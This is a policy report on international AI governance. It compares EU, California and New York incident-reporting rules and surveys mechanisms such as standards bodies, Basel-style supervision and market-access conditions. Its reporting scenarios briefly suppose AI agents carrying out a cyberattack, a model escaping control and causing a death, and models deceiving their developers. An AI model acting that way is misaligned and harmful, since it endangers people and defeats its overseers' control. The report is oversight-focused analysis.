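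The texts could lead to different results in a real case, the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents. A serious cyberattack falls into the Code's five-day category even if nobody is hurt. California's law would cover the same attack only if it caused death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if an agent had deceived its developer in the way described above.

Rules outside AI law can also apply. An attack that exposes personal data may require a report under the EU's data protection regulation, normally within 72 hours. China has general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents. Ahmed warned delegates that a mapping of AI laws alone would miss these duties.

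### Where equal words hide different duties

The deadlines are hard to compare because each runs from a different moment. The EU's runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. New York's runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's runs from when the developer "discovers" the incident, a term the law doesn't define.

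Suppose a model escapes control and kills someone. On day 3 the developer has good reason to suspect that its model was responsible, and on day 12 it confirms this. Its report to New York is due on day 6 and its report to the EU probably on day 13. California doesn't define "discovery", so the report there is due on day 18 if suspicion counts as discovery and on day 27 if only confirmation does.

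New York's law shares most of its definitions with California's because New York copied them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version of March 2026 closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment also changed the test for a "large" developer from computing power to revenue. This may make it easier for companies to comply in both states.

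But the California and New York laws still differ. California requires a large developer to publish a document describing how it "approaches" matters such as thresholds and safeguards. New York's law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A general account of a company's method could probably satisfy California's law but fall short of New York's. Both states also require large developers to summarize the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer specifies that other schedule in California, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

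Similar terms can mislead professional readers too. California's law requires every *frontier developer* to report incidents, whatever its revenue. A *large frontier developer*, roughly one with annual revenue of at least $500 million, must also publish a safety framework. CSIS describes the law as covering only developers that meet the revenue threshold, so a small company that relied on its comparison could miss a legal deadline. Drafters can use existing crosswalks to find the relevant clauses, but they should take the duties from the laws themselves.

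A representative of the United Arab Emirates told the July session that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk". The EU assigns levels of risk largely by use, the United States relies on voluntary measures and rules for particular sectors, and other countries require registration or labels. The same model can therefore be high-risk in one country and lightly regulated in another.

### Three ways to reduce the burden

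#### One form and the strictest deadline

A company could write a single nine-item report that satisfies all three texts and send it by the earliest deadline for that kind of incident. The EU initially asks for seven items: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. California and New York would add only two, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

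This solution needs no new law, so companies could adopt it immediately. Its main drawback is that they would have to report when they know least. The Code reduces this problem by letting companies record that some information is not yet available, and a common form should do the same. The strictest authority would also set the deadline for everyone. If one state cut its deadline to 12 hours, every recipient of the form would get an earlier and less reliable report.

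The form should let companies choose which authorities receive each incident report, rather than sending every report to all of them. According to CalMatters (2025), California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, and they go to legislators and the governor instead, sometimes with trade secrets removed. A theft of model weights that injures nobody is not a critical safety incident, so a company that reported it to California anyway might not have the same protection.

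#### A common core with local additions

Governments could agree on a short incident report that all of them accept and let each authority ask for more. The report might include the date, the model, what happened, who was harmed, what the company has done in response and whether the model was being used internally. The EU could still require a root cause analysis later.

It is difficult to choose which incidents belong in the core. Only two of the five hypothetical incidents, the attack on the power grid and the death after a loss of control, are reportable under all three texts. A core limited to those two would be easy to accept, but it would leave out stolen weights and deceptive models, the cases where a warning could still prevent serious harm. Including all five would require each jurisdiction to widen its rules.

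The wider core is worth the effort, but even it would leave gaps. Latvia's delegate said that the country's developers had to remove millions of articles by a coordinated disinformation network from the training data for an EU language model, and that no channel exists to warn others. None of the three texts clearly requires a report in this case. The delegate wanted incident reporting to cover damage to data.

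A common core also takes more work to run than a form. Governments would have to negotiate it, translate it and keep it up to date, and companies would still file several reports. The signatories of the Paris Call have agreed only to explore a mechanism for cooperating on incidents, so most of that work is still to be done.

#### Mutual recognition of reports

Under mutual recognition, a company would report once and other authorities would treat their own requirement as met. Both states have already drafted a limited version. As the full California section at Counsel Stack shows, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. It works as follows:

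1. The developer declares that it will follow the federal rule instead of the state one.
2. The state treats the developer as compliant for as long as it meets the federal rule.
3. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks the state law.
4. The state withdraws the designation if the federal rule is no longer equivalent.

New York's version is almost the same, but developers must send the state a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities. This is sensible, because otherwise a state could end up depending on the federal government to pass on reports.

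Neither clause will have much effect until a federal reporting rule exists, and neither applies to the EU or to other states. New York's duties otherwise add to those in other laws, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), so a report to California doesn't replace one to New York.

"Substantially equivalent" would be a demanding test if the clauses were extended to other jurisdictions. California could accept New York's reports, because they cover the same incidents and arrive sooner, but New York could not accept California's without giving up its 72-hour deadline. The EU and either state could recognize only some of each other's reports, because each side covers incidents that the other leaves out. They could start with deaths after a loss of control, for example, if the EU shortened its deadline for reporting them or New York accepted later reports.

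Mutual recognition would save companies the most work, but it is also the most demanding option for governments, because each authority has to trust the other to chase late reports, protect secrets and share what it learns. An advisory body would do better to recommend a common core first, and mutual recognition later for incidents that the authorities already define in the same way.

### The proposal for a common reference baseline

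Writing a crosswalk between every pair of frameworks soon becomes unmanageable, because 20 frameworks require 190 crosswalks. Comparing each framework with one shared text takes only 20. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, have proposed such a text. They led the Global Dialogue's discussions on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

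In their September 2026 article, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora call on the UN to develop a "common reference baseline for safety". They would ground it in human rights law and build it from the OECD Principles, the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, UNESCO's Recommendation, and the ISO and NIST standards that engineers already use. Governments could then see what minimum rules exist and decide what to add at home. A few countries would also test systems together in cross-border sandboxes, which are trials supervised by regulators, similar to those that financial regulators already run.

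Bogantes Zamora had been more specific in July, when she told the Dialogue that the world needs a common way to prove that people are applying AI principles, rather than more principles. Under Costa Rica's proposal, which she called minimal viable interoperability, countries would advance five parts before the 2027 session: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing in several languages. Mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates would come later. This order makes sense because regulators cannot judge whether another country's test is equivalent to their own if the two countries use different terms for what it measures.

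Speakers at the session disagreed about how similar the rules need to be. A facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization called harmonisation neither realistic nor entirely necessary, and compared AI governance to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work with adapters. Leonardo Cervera Navas, a senior EU data protection official, preferred the example of civil aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York.

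The reporting example supports a mixture of the two. A common form can accommodate different recipients and extra questions. But a stolen model can cause harm in any country, and a common form cannot produce a report where no law requires one.

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) proposed starting instead with a common testing framework, which the UN Panel and regulators would develop together. It would include shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements. This framework is narrower than the baseline that Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want, but their source texts largely lack thresholds.

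Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends coalitions of governments, researchers, civil society groups and AI laboratories that would each set practical standards for one shared problem, such as watermarking or detecting deepfakes. One could agree on a form for incident reports without waiting for a complete baseline, but coalitions working separately might create new inconsistencies.

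### What the UN and the OECD have supplied so far

The Dialogue's summary supports the baseline in general terms but doesn't adopt it. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the meeting brought together more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The last of the summary's four areas of convergence, as UN ODET describes them, is the need for cooperation to advance "inclusive and interoperable approaches". It also includes promoting coherence among existing initiatives, with the UN as the meeting place. It doesn't select any texts, duties or deadlines, so a government could support all of it without changing its reporting rules.

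The OECD (2026) took a similar position in a submission published a week before the meeting. It supports building on existing efforts and offers to help make approaches to AI governance interoperable and compatible. The OECD maintains both the AI Principles and the Hiroshima reporting framework, which gives it relevant experience but also an institutional interest in a baseline made from existing texts.

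Drafters could find some of the relevant standards in the database that ITU, ISO and IEC built for the AI standards exchange, which Ahmed named as one possible place to begin. But the database shows only which standards exist, so someone still has to read each pair and decide whether meeting a requirement in one would satisfy the other. The three organisations' summits would be a good place to review that work, because the people who wrote the standards could correct mistakes.

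The baseline therefore has supporters and sources but no agreed text. If the UN writes one, national governments will still have to decide whether to give it legal force.

### Whether a baseline inherits the gaps in its sources

A UN baseline built only from existing texts will miss any measure those texts lack. CSIS found that nine frameworks converge on four measures: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. It called the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator". Negotiators tend to drop stronger measures. Lawmakers in California and New York removed compulsory outside evaluation from their bills, and the newer state bills do not require the ability to shut a model down completely.

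Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose that companies release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. None of the four documents they name contains such a rule, and under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own thresholds. The four documents also set no deadline for reporting an incident. A baseline that copied them could ask developers to share information about incidents but resolve none of the conflicts between the rules in the EU, California and New York, even though all three would match it.

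Agreement among the sources is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people shaped them. Bengio supported an earlier California bill and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. CSIS found that the same few companies and many of the same civil society groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent. A baseline that weighted each text equally would count some people's views several times and leave others out.

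Supporters can reply that the baseline is meant as a minimum, and that countries would remain free to adopt stricter rules. A government with few AI specialists would get a usable standard much sooner than if the UN started from nothing. New negotiations would also face the same company and government objections that weakened the existing texts. Comparing those texts in a table is also a good way to find requirements that are missing from all of them.

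This reply is convincing only if the UN publishes the empty rows along with the full ones. Otherwise companies could treat the points of agreement as all that anyone expects of them. For incident reports, the UN could list stolen weights, deceptive models and poisoned training data as gaps and propose a deadline for each. It could then ask governments at the May 2027 session to accept the proposals or explain their objections.

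## Getting advice adopted in national law and practice

Even if governments agree in May 2027 on a common form for incident reports, no developer will have to fill it in until a law, a contract or a regulator requires it. European product law, food safety, aviation and banking have dealt with this problem for decades and offer useful models. In each field, experts or officials write a text with little or no legal force of its own, and a separate mechanism gives governments or companies a reason to follow it.

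### Harmonised standards in the European Union

The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as managing risks and keeping logs, and leaves the technical details to standards. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The procedure has four steps:

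1. The Commission asks one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations for a standard. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint committee on the subject in June 2021.
2. The committee's experts write the text. Commission officials attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they neither draft nor vote.
3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act.
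4. If it approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A company that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*: authorities treat it as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The company may ignore the standard, but must then prove compliance another way, which usually costs more and is less certain to succeed.

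A member state cannot opt out of the Act, but both member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard they consider too weak. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to that standard.

The main failure so far has been delay. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, reports that the standards were due by August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC had a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts and agreed to skip the usual final vote on any draft that did well in consultation, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

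By early December 2026 only one standard, EN 18286, had completed all four steps. It covers the quality management systems that Article 17 of the Act requires. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and that it took legal effect on 14 October. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft, listed for January 2027 in iTeh's *prEN 18282* (2026). The risk management standard was due on 30 March 2027, according to iTeh's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

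The delay in standards has already affected the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until standards or similar help were available, with a final date after which the duties would apply regardless. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

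Even the new dates leave companies little time. EN 18286 took 94 days to get from adoption to publication in the Official Journal. If the risk management standard is adopted on time and takes as long, it will be published in early July 2027, five months before companies must comply. The Commission is writing fallback guidelines in case standards are late again, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. These would set out what the Commission expects but would not give companies a presumption of conformity.

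Campaigners also object to private organisations writing texts with so much legal weight. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominate the work on AI. When it asked the Commission who employed the experts, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing this. On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the process more transparent (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The finished standards have also been hard to read without paying. In 2024 the EU's top court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing some of them (Euronews, 2024).

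An international body could use this route by getting its advice into an ISO/IEC standard that CEN and CENELEC then adopt. But the standard has to fit the law. ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management, yet CEN and CENELEC wrote what Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, calls a home-grown standard. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly helps an organisation meet objectives it sets for itself, while Article 17 requires a system for complying with the Act.

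The route is also limited because the Commission's request covers only high-risk systems, not the bans in Article 5 or the duties for frontier models.

### Food standards and trade law

The Codex Alimentarius is a collection of international food standards, including limits on pesticides and additives. In 1963, the UN's food and health agencies founded the commission that adopts these standards, and nearly every country is now a member. Independent expert committees first assess the science, for example by estimating how much of a pesticide residue a person can safely eat every day. Government delegates then choose the limits, by consensus if possible and by majority vote if not.

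Codex standards were purely voluntary until the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health came into force in 1995. WTO members must now base their food safety rules on Codex standards where these exist. If a country's rule conforms to Codex, the WTO presumes it is lawful. A country may set stricter rules if it has a scientific justification, normally a risk assessment. It may also act provisionally while the evidence is insufficient, as long as it seeks more.

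This gave the standards force and made them much harder to agree on. The EU had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1995 Codex adopted limits for several of the hormones by 33 votes to 29. The United States and Canada challenged the ban, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban and accepted American tariffs on goods worth about $117 million a year. In 2012 Codex approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67, but the EU and China kept their bans on it.

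In Codex, expert committees estimate the risk, and a separate group of governments decides how much risk to accept. The UN Panel on AI resembles the expert committees, but no group of governments has the job of turning the Panel's estimates into limits.

Trade law would also support AI standards less strongly than food standards. The WTO's food agreement names Codex, but no WTO agreement names a body for AI. The agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base product rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. But it covers only goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, for which the equivalent rules are weaker.

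Who can join a body also affects whether its standards count as international. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat one definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna as an international standard because countries could join the group behind it only by invitation. AI standards from the G7 or the signatories of the Seoul Declaration could be rejected for the same reason, while an ISO/IEC standard would be more likely to qualify.

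### Aviation standards: comply or give notice

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. Technical panels draft its standards, and a council of 36 states adopts them by a two-thirds vote as annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. A new annex or amendment takes effect unless a majority of all members reject it.

The Convention obliges states to make their rules as uniform as practicable. A state that can't or won't follow a standard doesn't need permission to differ, but it must notify ICAO of the difference, and has 60 days to do so after an amendment.

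The pressure to comply comes mostly from other states. Under the Convention, they must recognise a country's aircraft and crew certificates if its requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards, and may refuse them otherwise. Airlines from a country with poor oversight can therefore lose their routes abroad. ICAO has audited national oversight since 1999, and the EU and the United States also make their own assessments and use them to restrict airlines.

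The system of notices depends on states reporting their differences honestly and completely, and they often fail to do so. When countries recognise each other's decisions, one regulator's mistake can also spread to the others. The American regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and many other countries relied on its decision. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. AI regulators that recognise each other's tests would run the same risk if the first regulator had relied on the developer's own checks.

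### Banking rules and peer review

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, has written common rules for banks since the 1970s. These rules include how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The Committee's charter states that its decisions have no legal force, but members commit to adopting the rules at home, where legislators or supervisors make them binding.

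Reviewers from other members then compare each jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text and publish a grade on a four-point scale, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009, works in a similar way on risks to the whole financial system. Its members also agree to peer reviews and to assessments by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A poor result can worry investors and other supervisors, but it brings no legal penalty.

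A member can therefore depart from the rules if it is willing to accept a bad grade. In 2014 the reviewers gave the EU the second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant", but the EU kept one of the main departures, an exemption for certain derivatives.

Members can also apply a rule to fewer banks than its purpose suggests. The Basel rules are meant for internationally active banks, and in 2019 American regulators relaxed a liquidity requirement for many smaller banks. Silicon Valley Bank, which was not subject to the full requirement, collapsed in March 2023 after customers rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank would not have met the requirement as it stood before 2019. The bank might have failed anyway, but supervisors would have been warned earlier.

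### Which of these suit AI

Frontier AI has few developers, changes quickly and involves many commercial and security secrets. These features favour some of the four mechanisms over others.

| Mechanism | Few developers | Fast change | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | The same companies may dominate the drafting | Poor: years from request to legal effect | Manageable for company processes, harder for dangerous capabilities |
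| Codex and trade law | Most countries that vote have no developer | Poor: needs fairly settled science | Poor: a dispute turns on evidence that both sides can examine |
| ICAO | Good: few national regulators to audit closely | Mixed: quick to take effect, slow to draft | Good: auditors examine the regulator more than the product |
| Basel and the Financial Stability Board | Good: a few supervisors watch a few large firms | Mixed: guidance can be quick, major reforms take years | Good: supervisors already handle confidential data |

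The banking model fits the most dangerous capabilities best. Supervisors could compare confidential test results, agree on a threshold and change it without a new treaty. The United States and China are also both members of the Basel Committee, and have kept working together there through years of trade disputes.

But Basel's members had laws, inspectors and powers over banks before they began to coordinate. American federal testing of frontier models is voluntary, so an American supervisor on a similar AI committee might agree to a threshold it could not enforce. Countries with frontier developers would need to give their supervisors legal powers before they begin to coordinate, or at least at the same time.

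ICAO's approach suits minimum standards for all countries, such as a requirement to report serious incidents. A government that rejected a 72-hour deadline would have to declare its own, so companies and other governments would at least know about the difference.

Banking supervisors could also act before an AI committee exists. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora cite Andrew Bailey, head of the Financial Stability Board, who warned the G20 that an attack on one weakness could spread rapidly because so many financial institutions depend on the same few AI models and cloud providers. Supervisors can already set conditions for banks that buy outside services, so they could require evidence of independent testing. This requirement would affect AI developers through some of their largest customers, but it would directly protect only financial uses of AI.

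### Connecting the UN Panel to the Global Dialogue

The formal link between the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue is weak. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, but governments do not have to respond to the findings or say which ones they reject.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complain that scientists and diplomats are working separately, with no structured way to talk to one another. They want a formal channel from the Panel into the Dialogue's negotiating process set up before the May 2027 session.

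Whether the Dialogue has a negotiating process depends partly on what counts as negotiation. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) calls it a "non-negotiating format" in which governments, companies and scientists exchange practices and review evidence. Governments will not draft a treaty there, but the co-chairs must consult them on common understandings for the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, and scientific advice could inform those consultations.

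The separation is also incomplete. On 22 November 2026, the day before the Bridgetown summit, the Panel released a brief on AI capacity. allAfrica reports that Secretary-General Guterres drew attention to the brief at the summit, particularly its case for countries testing AI systems in their own languages. But this depended on good timing and on the interest of Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December.

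Climate diplomacy offers a precedent for more regular exchanges between negotiators and scientists. In a series of sessions between 2013 and 2015, negotiators questioned climate scientists directly about whether a limit of 2°C of warming was adequate. The final report concluded that 2°C was not a safe limit, which helped the countries pressing for 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement.

An equivalent for AI could be fairly simple. In January, governments would send the Panel a short list of questions, such as which tests best reveal a dangerous cyber capability. Panel members would answer in writing in March and take follow-up questions in an open session. In May, the Dialogue's co-chairs would record which findings governments accepted, which they disputed and what they planned to do. The Panel would still make no recommendations, so the exchange should fit within its mandate.

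The UN gave the Dialogue no new regular budget, which is a practical obstacle. A bigger one is that it is not clear where governments would turn the advice into agreed rules. Camelli and de Mooij propose that governments negotiate a single framework with six annexes, one of them on testing frontier models. Separate annexes could let governments update the tests without renegotiating the rest of the framework, as they do in aviation. But if governments cannot negotiate in the Dialogue, they will have to use the General Assembly or a new body.

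### Market access as a lever

Governments can also make compliance a condition of selling in their markets. The IDAIS scientists proposed this in 2024, along with an international audit of each country's rules. They did not explain who would appoint the auditors or how countries would enforce the condition at the border.

Robert Trager and colleagues had worked out a fuller version the year before, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Trager and Bengio also co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues, which names ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, a body that fights money laundering, as models for an AI organisation. The proposal works as follows:

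1. An international AI organisation sets minimum standards for how governments oversee civilian AI.
2. It checks whether each jurisdiction has adopted and enforced them, and certifies those that have. It does not certify companies or models.
3. Certified jurisdictions ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.
4. They may also refuse to export essential inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified jurisdictions.

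Certification could require a jurisdiction to apply both kinds of trade restriction, so each newly certified jurisdiction would increase the pressure on the others. Trager and colleagues suggest regulating models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for the most capable models.

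Certifying jurisdictions is technically easier than certifying models. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's safety institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe. An auditor can still establish whether a country has a competent regulator with the power to stop a release. But a competent regulator with poor tests will miss dangerous models, so a certified jurisdiction could still export one.

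In November 2026, Macron made a looser suggestion, that market access should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles. The account in allAfrica does not specify whether companies or their governments would have to accept them, or who would check. A company could sign the Call, change very little and keep its access, so the condition would be serious only if governments first turned the principles into duties an inspector could check.

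#### Whose market is large enough

The power of a market-access condition depends on what a company would lose by leaving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that meeting a new safety rule costs a developer $1 billion a year. The developer earns $4 billion a year in profit in a large market and $10 million in each of 30 small countries. It will comply if the large market sets the rule. If all 30 small countries set the rule together, the developer would lose only $300 million a year by leaving, so it will leave.

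The calculation changes once the large market requires test results. If the developer can send the same results to a small country for $5 million, it will do so to keep a profit of $10 million. Small countries can therefore gain protection by accepting evidence that a large market already requires. But they give up most of their influence over the tests, which may not cover their languages or the ways their people use AI.

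#### Objections

Trade law does not rule out such conditions, but it limits their design. In the closest precedent, the United States banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, because American officials had demanded essentially the same programme as their own and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that allowed different programmes of comparable effectiveness. An AI condition would be safer if it likewise gave every country the same opportunity to qualify and accepted different laws that achieve the same result.

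Winning a case at the WTO might not settle a dispute today, because the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since the end of 2019. A losing government can appeal and leave the case undecided. Governments may also claim that a restriction protects national security, which trade judges are reluctant to question. This makes it easier to impose market-access conditions, including ones that protect a country's own AI companies in the name of safety.

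The sovereignty objection is that foreign auditors would judge a country's laws and perhaps see secrets about its most valuable companies. The United States rejects international regulation of AI and could retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Europe's market is large enough to influence American developers, but its exporters also need American customers. A dispute over AI safety could easily spread to trade in goods such as cars.

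Small states have a different reason to worry, because a similar system has already affected them. The Financial Action Task Force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold of the IMF estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Barbados, the host of the Bridgetown summit, was on the list from 2020 to 2024. A similar list for AI could punish governments for lacking staff, even if nobody in the country had built a dangerous model.

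The supply-chain rule could spread the burden further. A furniture maker in Kenya might have to prove that none of its suppliers had used a design program from an uncertified country. Few small companies could do this, and the connection with safety would be remote.

The scheme would be fairer if it required certification only in countries where someone develops models above a threshold. Camelli and de Mooij cite an ITU finding that more than 150 countries have no data centres for AI work. Those countries could keep their market access without building an expensive regulator for an industry they don't have. A condition on the sale of the models would also be easier to enforce and defend than one on everything companies make with them.

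### Cross-border sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes usually limit the number of users and the length of a trial. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want countries that run cross-border sandboxes to publish what they learn. Their model is the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators.

Suppose regulators in Costa Rica, Kenya and Singapore test the same AI medical advice system. They agree on the tasks and the record format, but each applies its own law. If the system gives good advice in English but dangerous advice in Swahili, all three will know before a wider release. They will also learn where one country's evidence doesn't satisfy another's rules, which is hard to predict from reading the rules.

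A sandbox changes practice only if regulators give weight to its results afterwards. Under the AI Act, authorities give participating companies a report on the trial, and other authorities must take it into account when they assess whether the system complies. Companies that follow the sandbox's guidance in good faith are also protected from fines under the Act, but they remain liable for any harm they cause. For a cross-border sandbox, each regulator would have to commit to something similar in advance.

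Sandboxes have limits as a source of common standards. Companies volunteer for them, so regulators may see the more careful developers and miss the reckless ones. Sandbox trials also involve real users, which makes them unsuitable for testing whether a model can carry out a severe cyberattack. That test should be done on an isolated network, with specialists authorized to see the results.

### Safety institutes as carriers of standards

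Government safety institutes can get a standard put into practice because they work with both regulators and developers. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* emphasises that they combine technical staff, government status and the ability to bring companies and researchers together.

An institute might use a new test on several models and publish the method. Other institutes would repeat the test and correct it. A regulator could then require the method, or a government department could write it into its contracts with AI suppliers. Contracts need no new legislation, so they are often the quickest way to get companies to follow a standard, but they apply only to companies that want to sell to the government.

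ISO and IEC fund much of their work by selling standards, so they charge for most of them. Institutes don't depend on these sales and can publish their methods for free, which helps small companies and poorer countries.

The same paper describes a 2024 plan by NIST, the American standards agency, that separates subjects ready for standards from those that need more research. The plan put testing methods and plans for responding to incidents in the first group, and techniques for explaining a model's internal workings in the second. This is a sensible order for an advisory body too, since a standard based on immature science may require companies to produce evidence that means very little.

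Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would give the institutes much more power. A network of institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would then be regulators, and companies that now share models with them voluntarily might become less open.

The institutes also depend on their governments. In 2025, Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes and changed the institutes' priorities. A test method is more likely to survive such a change if several institutes use it than if it exists only in one institute's software.

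### Matching the output to the mechanism

An advisory body can send different kinds of advice by different routes. A slow committee can handle management standards, because good record-keeping will probably change little between 2027 and 2029. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities must be set faster, and much of the evidence for them is secret. Test methods need repeated use before any government makes them compulsory.

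A red line that bans a use of AI, such as social scoring, needs national law and ordinary courts, while one that bans a capability needs supervisors who can inspect developers' models. Governments can support either kind of ban by making market access conditional on compliance, but only after they have agreed on what compliance means.

| Output | Mechanism that suits it | What creates the duty | Main weakness |
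|---|---|---|---|
| Red line on a use, such as social scoring | National law, with ICAO-style notice of differences | Legislation in each country | States may fail to report differences |
| Red line on a capability, such as severe cyberattacks | A Basel-style committee of supervisors, later backed by market access | Powers that each government gives its supervisor | Fails if a major AI power stays out |
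| Test methods | Safety institutes, with cross-border sandboxes for ordinary uses | A regulator's rule or a government contract | Depends on access to models |
| Management standards | ISO/IEC standards, adapted as EU harmonised standards where the law requires it | The AI Act, with a presumption of conformity for those who follow the standard | Slow, and open to influence by large companies |

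## Revising the scope as AI changes

AI will keep changing after a standard takes effect, and the risks on a body's first list may not be the ones that matter five years later. The usual advice is to start with a few severe risks and widen the scope later, as the GCSP article recommended. Governments have tried this in at least two treaties, with very different results. The Montreal Protocol began with eight chemicals and now controls nearly a hundred. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on any binding rules.

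### How the Montreal Protocol grew

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to limit five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, and three halons, used to put out fires. The original text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required only modest cuts from 1986 levels. Developing countries that used very little of these chemicals could delay each step by ten years.

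Governments twice agreed to tighten this schedule before its first cut was due. The dates below are for developed countries. The dates for halons and the added CFCs in 1990 come from Enviropedia's *Montreal Protocol*, and the final phase-out dates come from SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*.

| Agreed | Original five CFCs | Halons | Chemicals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989; 20% cut from July 1993; 50% from July 1998 | Freeze in 1992 | – |
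| London, 1990 | 50% cut by 1995; 85% by 1997; 100% by 2000 | 50% cut by 1995; 100% by 2000 | Ten more CFCs (100% by 2000) and two solvents |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 100% by the end of 1995 | 100% by the end of 1993 | HCFCs, HBFCs and methyl bromide |

Developing countries had until 2010 to give up CFCs and halons. Production of ozone-depleting substances eventually fell by 98%, according to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*.

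The first cuts were small, but the 1987 text already contained the procedures for increasing them:

1. **Review.** From 1990, and at least every four years after that, governments had to assess the limits against current science. They had to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment.
2. **Adjustment.** Governments could change the size and timing of the cuts for any listed chemical. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided it represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision bound every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after they received notice.
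3. **A strict default.** The 50% cut would happen unless a two-thirds majority voted to stop it, so the governments that wanted to delay were the ones that needed the votes.

An adjustment can be very small. One decision in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered a percentage in the cap on HCFCs by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight".

But governments can't use an adjustment to add a chemical. They have needed an amendment to do that, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The London amendment took two years to come into force. So the Protocol is much better evidence that a body can tighten a narrow list than that it can easily widen one.

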